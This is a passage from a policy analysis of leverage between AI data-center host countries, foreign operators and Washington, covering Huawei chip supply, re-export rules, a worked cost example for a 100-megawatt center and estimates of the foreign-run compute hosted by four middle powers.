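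Huawei planned to grow quickly, and Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that it aimed to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. On paper, a 910C has about four-fifths the computing power of an H100, so the plan amounts to about 480,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than a quarter of the two million that Leicht thought the Emirates alone might reach.

If Huawei met its production target and exported a tenth of its chips, buyers outside China would share 60,000. Washington has agreed to let Qatar buy up to five times that many American chips. If each Blackwell chip does the work of 2.3 H100s, Huawei's whole planned output would supply only about a third of the computing in a gigawatt campus holding 600,000 Blackwells.

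In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had approached customers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand about a few thousand older chips but had not completed a sale. All these figures date from 2025 and rest partly on plans, so Huawei may have had more to offer by late 2026, but it would have needed several times more to replace Nvidia at a large site.

Switching to Chinese chips also carries a legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls, because Huawei may have used American technology to make them. A host that Washington had already cut off might ignore the warning, but its banks and national AI company might still heed it. G42 gave up its Chinese technology to get American chips. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes the Gulf as having made a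 huge bet on Nvidia.

CSIS was right to treat China as an alternative for some purposes. A few thousand Huawei chips would not fill the data halls that an American operator had left, but they could run a downloadable Chinese model and keep a government's essential services going, which would reduce the harm from an American cutoff.

The Abu Dhabi fund MGX recently increased its investment in a data center near Paris led by Mistral, a French AI company. Just Security describes this as an attempt to keep options outside both the American and Chinese systems. But Mistral makes models, not chips, so the project doesn't provide a substitute for Nvidia's chips.

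### Taking the chips to another country

Re-export rules can prevent operators as well as hosts from moving chips out of a country. An American company that wanted to move machines from Abu Dhabi to Saudi Arabia would need a license. If BIS took as long as it did with G42's first chips, the operator could wait six months, giving the host time to prepare to block the shipment.

The operator could more easily send the chips to a close ally. Under the December 2026 rules, the destination country does not trigger a license requirement when a company moves chips to Britain or Canada for its own use. An American company could also send them to Malaysia, subject to the reporting rules. Returning the chips to the United States is not a re-export, though a license for the original sale might still contain conditions that apply.

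American operators therefore have more to fear from the host's customs officers than from BIS. A local company such as G42 has fewer options, because the exception for Malaysia and the other four countries covers only companies headquartered in the United States. The same rules make seized chips harder to sell. A host could smuggle them to China, but a legitimate buyer would need American permission, and buying without it would put its own chip supply at risk.

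### Which side the controls favor

The export controls give the United States an advantage over a host that plans to keep expanding its data centers. Qatar has the most reason to be careful, since it was still waiting for most or all of its promised chips in December 2026. The Emirates have more freedom, because G42 and the other approved buyers can order chips without seeking approval each time. The country could try to stockpile chips before a dispute, but they would lose value in storage.

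The advantage shifts toward the host once a large set of new chips is running, no important delivery is due for several years, and the operator has no other powered site. The host is safe from a refusal to supply chips only if all three conditions hold. If another site is available, Washington can easily send the chips there, and if a delivery is due soon, the host stands to lose it.

Washington and the operator can also want different things. The operator might prefer to pay the host a modest sum and keep its site, while Washington refuses to allow new chips there to discourage other hosts from making demands. The operator then loses the money it spent on the building and the income it expected from the next generation of chips. A careful operator would want to know its government's plans before rejecting a host's demand.

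## A worked example: what a host could extract over a site's life

An operator deciding whether to meet a host's demand has to compare it with the cost of a stoppage. The host has to consider what the dispute would cost it. The example below illustrates both calculations for a hypothetical 100-megawatt center and is not a forecast. Some inputs are published estimates, and the rest are assumptions that readers can replace with their own.

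### What the operator would pay

To avoid a stoppage, an operator would pay at most the center's monthly earnings multiplied by the number of months needed to restore the work elsewhere, plus the value of any property it could not recover from the site.

This example starts from Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate that a new center would earn nearly $200 million a month. They assume that a Blackwell chip rents for $10 an hour and is busy 70% of the time, so it brings in about $5,100 a month. At that rate, the center would have roughly 39,000 chips. OpenAI's center in Abilene fits more chips into each megawatt, which would raise the revenue estimate, while discounts for large customers would lower it. Rental prices also vary by country. For an older generation of Nvidia chips, they were 23% higher in South Korea, though most of the other countries in the study were within 10% of one another.

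The operator loses less than its full revenue, because a stopped center uses almost no electricity and needs less maintenance. Electricity costs less than 5% of revenue in the Carnegie model. If the other savings are about as large, the operator saves $20 million a month, which leaves a loss of $180 million.

By year four the chips earn much less. According to a note in the Carnegie Endowment study, monthly revenue could fall into the tens of millions before the operator replaces them. Suppose it falls to $80 million. The center still costs as much to run, so the operator would lose $60 million a month, a third of the original amount.

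The Carnegie model assumes that the chips are replaced every four years and that each new set earns about as much as the last did when new. New chips do more work per watt, but each unit of work sells for less, and the two roughly cancel out. The year-one figures therefore apply again just after each replacement.

| How the operator restores the work | Months lost | Revenue lost in year one | Earnings lost in year one or just after a refresh | Earnings lost in year four |
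|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity elsewhere | 1 | $0.2 billion | $0.18 billion | $0.06 billion |
| Chips moved to an empty building with power | 6 | $1.2 billion | $1.08 billion | $0.36 billion |
| A new site | 24 | $4.8 billion | $4.32 billion | $1.44 billion |

The year-one figures for a new site are too high, because rental prices would keep falling during a two-year stoppage. Suppose monthly earnings would have dropped to $100 million in year two, $80 million in year three and $60 million in year four, close to the pattern in Zeoli's H100 example. The loss over the first two years would then be about $3.4 billion instead of $4.3 billion.

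None of these figures includes lost property. At the Abu Dhabi campus's price per megawatt, a 100-megawatt center would cost $3 billion, about $2.4 billion of it for chips and other IT equipment. An operator with spare capacity would lose $180 million in earnings from a stoppage, but about $2.6 billion in total if the host never let it retrieve its new equipment.

But if the host expects to pay full compensation for keeping the equipment, its loss rises by as much as the operator's, so the difference between the two losses stays the same. The rest of the example therefore leaves property out.

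### Before and after a refresh

One month before a refresh, the old chips have only about $60 million left to earn. If the operator has another powered building ready for the new chips, the host can threaten only that remaining revenue. The operator knows the refresh date years ahead, so it can start building an alternative in time.

An operator without an alternative has more to lose, because its next chips would start work late. In the Carnegie Endowment model, an 18-month delay costs an American center $877 million. At that rate, a two-year delay would cost a little over $1 billion. But the operator has not yet spent the $2.4 billion for new equipment, and it can withhold that money until the host agrees to its terms.

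Once the new chips are running, an operator that needs two years to build another site stands to lose between $3.4 billion and $4.3 billion, three to four times as much as just before the refresh. The host therefore has the most leverage just after a refresh and the least just before one. But if it makes a large demand in year one, the operator may have built somewhere else by year four.

The change may not be sudden. The Carnegie model allows a year for a new center to reach full capacity, and a refresh could also take months, so the host's leverage would peak when the hall was full. An operator can replace half its chips every two years instead. With the monthly earnings assumed above, the center would then earn $130 million a month in one year and $80 million in the next, rather than falling from $180 million to $60 million over four years. The host's leverage would vary less, with a lower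 peak and a higher low point.

### What the host would lose

The host's direct losses are small. If a state-owned utility stopped supplying the center, it would lose less than $10 million a month in electricity payments but save on fuel, so its net loss might be $5 million a month. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that India's tax holiday could save a 100-megawatt center more than half a billion dollars over the twelve years of their model. A host without such a tax break could therefore collect about $3.5 million a month in taxes.

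Few people would lose their jobs. *Mapping the UK's data centres build-out* (Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy, 2026) cites American data center deals worth about $10 billion that created an estimated 837 permanent jobs. At that rate, a $3 billion center would employ about 250 people. If each earned $100,000 a year, their wages would total about $2 million a month.

Together these losses are about $10 million a month, a small fraction of what the operator loses. But the host keeps losing money until the site has a new tenant, even after the operator has moved its work elsewhere. If finding that tenant takes two years, the host loses $240 million. That is more than the $180 million an operator with spare capacity would lose, so the host could not credibly threaten that operator even if nobody retaliated.

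If the home state also refused to license replacement chips, the site might stay empty for four years, and the direct loss would double to $480 million.

Losing access to foreign AI services could cost the host much more. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) puts AI use at 70.1% of the working-age population in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States. Suppose a host has 20 million working-age people, 40% of them use AI, and losing American services would cost each user $20 a month in wasted time and poorer work. The country would lose $160 million a month, almost as much as the operator would, and $960 million in six months.

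The $20 figure is a guess, and people could switch to downloadable models. No government has yet imposed such a broad cutoff on a host. The closest case is the withdrawal of Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026, which the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* (2026) described as "a warning shot" for Britain.

A stoppage could also scare off other investors. CITP counts 10.88 gigawatts of announced or permitted data centers in the United Kingdom. If a tenth of them went elsewhere, and each 100 megawatts would have brought in $10 million a month, Britain would lose about $1.3 billion a year. This is probably too high, because many of the projects are not for AI and some would never have opened. Even so, a country with many planned data centers probably has more to lose from a damaged reputation than from one empty site.

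### Where the threat stops working

The table shows how long the operator would have to go without the work before it lost more than the host did and the threat became credible.

| What the host would lose | Year one, or just after a refresh | Year four |
|---|---|---|
| $240 million: the site is empty for two years | 1.3 months | 4 months |
| $1.2 billion: the country also goes six months without American AI services | 6.7 months | 20 months |
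| $2.5 billion: investors also stay away for a year | 14 months | 42 months |

If the host risked only an empty site, an operator that could move its chips to another building in six months would pay to avoid a stoppage in year one. If the two sides split the benefit of avoiding it equally, the operator would pay $420 million. That is three and a half years of the host's normal income from the center, so a government short of money might be tempted. If the home state could credibly threaten to withdraw AI services for six months, the host would lose $120 million more than the operator in a stoppage and could extract nothing.

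An operator that needed 24 months to build a new site would be much worse off. In year one it would pay about $2 billion if the host risked only an empty site, and $910 million if the host risked all three losses. In year four it would pay $600 million in the first case and nothing in the second. Falling rental prices would reduce the largest of these amounts.

The bottom-right figure means little in practice, because the operator would replace its old chips long before 42 months had passed. A host facing all three losses would therefore have no credible threat in year four.

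In year one, each extra month of restoration time adds $180 million to the operator's loss. The home state can offset the added leverage by threatening the host with another $180 million in losses, or the operator can offset it by paying for standby capacity. Standby capacity is the more reliable defense because it works even if the host doubts that the home state would retaliate.

### How much AI compute four middle powers host

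The example concerns one center and one operator, but a host that wanted to pressure Washington would need enough foreign-run compute to affect the United States as a whole.

Nobody publishes the amount of foreign-run AI compute in each country, so the shares for the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Canada are rough estimates based on data centers of every kind. Knight Frank's *Data Centres*, a forecast by a property consultancy, puts the world's live data center capacity in 2025 at about 60 gigawatts, with 18% of it in Europe. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives Europe only about 5% of the world's AI compute, a little over a quarter of its share of data center capacity. The estimates below apply the same ratio to each country's share of data center capacity.

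| Country | Share of all data center capacity | Estimated share of AI compute | Estimated foreign-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About 3% | 0.8–0.9% | Nearly all of that |
| Japan | About 3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Canada | 1.3%, counting only Toronto and Montreal | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| South Korea | No comparable figure | Close to zero | Close to zero |

Britain had 2.0 gigawatts of data centers at the end of 2025 according to CITP, or 1.76 gigawatts according to the property firm's figures in Computer Weekly's *Data dive*. Computer Weekly ranks Japan just ahead of Britain, but MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), which counts servers instead of megawatts, ranks Japan behind, with 2.2 million to Britain's 2.7 million. The table therefore treats the two as equal. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major AI cluster publicly known to be operating in South Korea.

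The last column is less certain. Amro Awad, an engineer at the University of Oxford, says foreign cloud providers own and run the overwhelming majority of computing infrastructure in Britain. There is no similar statement for Japan or Canada, so their figures use 56%, the share of AI data center investment outside the United States that Richardson and colleagues traced to American operators. Richardson and colleagues also found more than $10 billion of South Korean projects without an identifiable American or Chinese operator.

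These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* puts 86% of the world's data center capacity in the United States and China, which would leave all other countries combined with less than Knight Frank estimates for Europe alone. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also cautions that a cluster's location does not determine who owns it or who can use it. Better data might change the order of the four countries but would probably not show any of them to be a major compute power. In May 2025, Epoch AI described even Japan's role in AI clusters as marginal.

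### A problem for a company or for Washington

Foreign-run AI compute in these four countries totals about 1.5% of the world's supply, far below the 5% that Leicht uses as the threshold for an oil power. If world capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the industry adds that much in six days. TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World's Top 20 Datacenter Markets* reports much slower growth of 36% a year for the large cloud companies' data centers of all kinds, but even that rate would add it in less than three weeks. Customers have already booked much of the new capacity, so some would still have to wait if these machines stopped. For the United States as a whole, though, the loss would be minor unless the machines were doing urgent work, such as military work in a war.

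Losing the center could be serious for a single company. If each Blackwell chip does the work of 2.3 H100s, the center in the example equals about 90,000 H100s, or about 5% of the 1.7 million or so that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI uses. OpenAI might also have to turn to its competitors for help, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

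A host's leverage also depends on whom its data centers serve. Computer Weekly compared each country's data center capacity with the size of its economy. The ratio is low in Britain and Japan, which suggests that their data centers mostly serve domestic businesses. If the British government shut them down, it would hurt British companies first. The ratio is high in Ireland, Malaysia and Indonesia, which process more data for other countries, so more of the harm from a shutdown there could fall on foreigners.

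South Korea and Canada have plans for much larger sites. Europe 2031 lists announced projects totaling 4 gigawatts in South Korea and 3.6 gigawatts in Canada. Each total is more than a tenth of the roughly 30 gigawatts of AI data centers that the world had at the start of 2026. The same forecast puts the world total at about 370 gigawatts by 2031, so if both countries finish these projects by then, each will have about 1% of the world's capacity.
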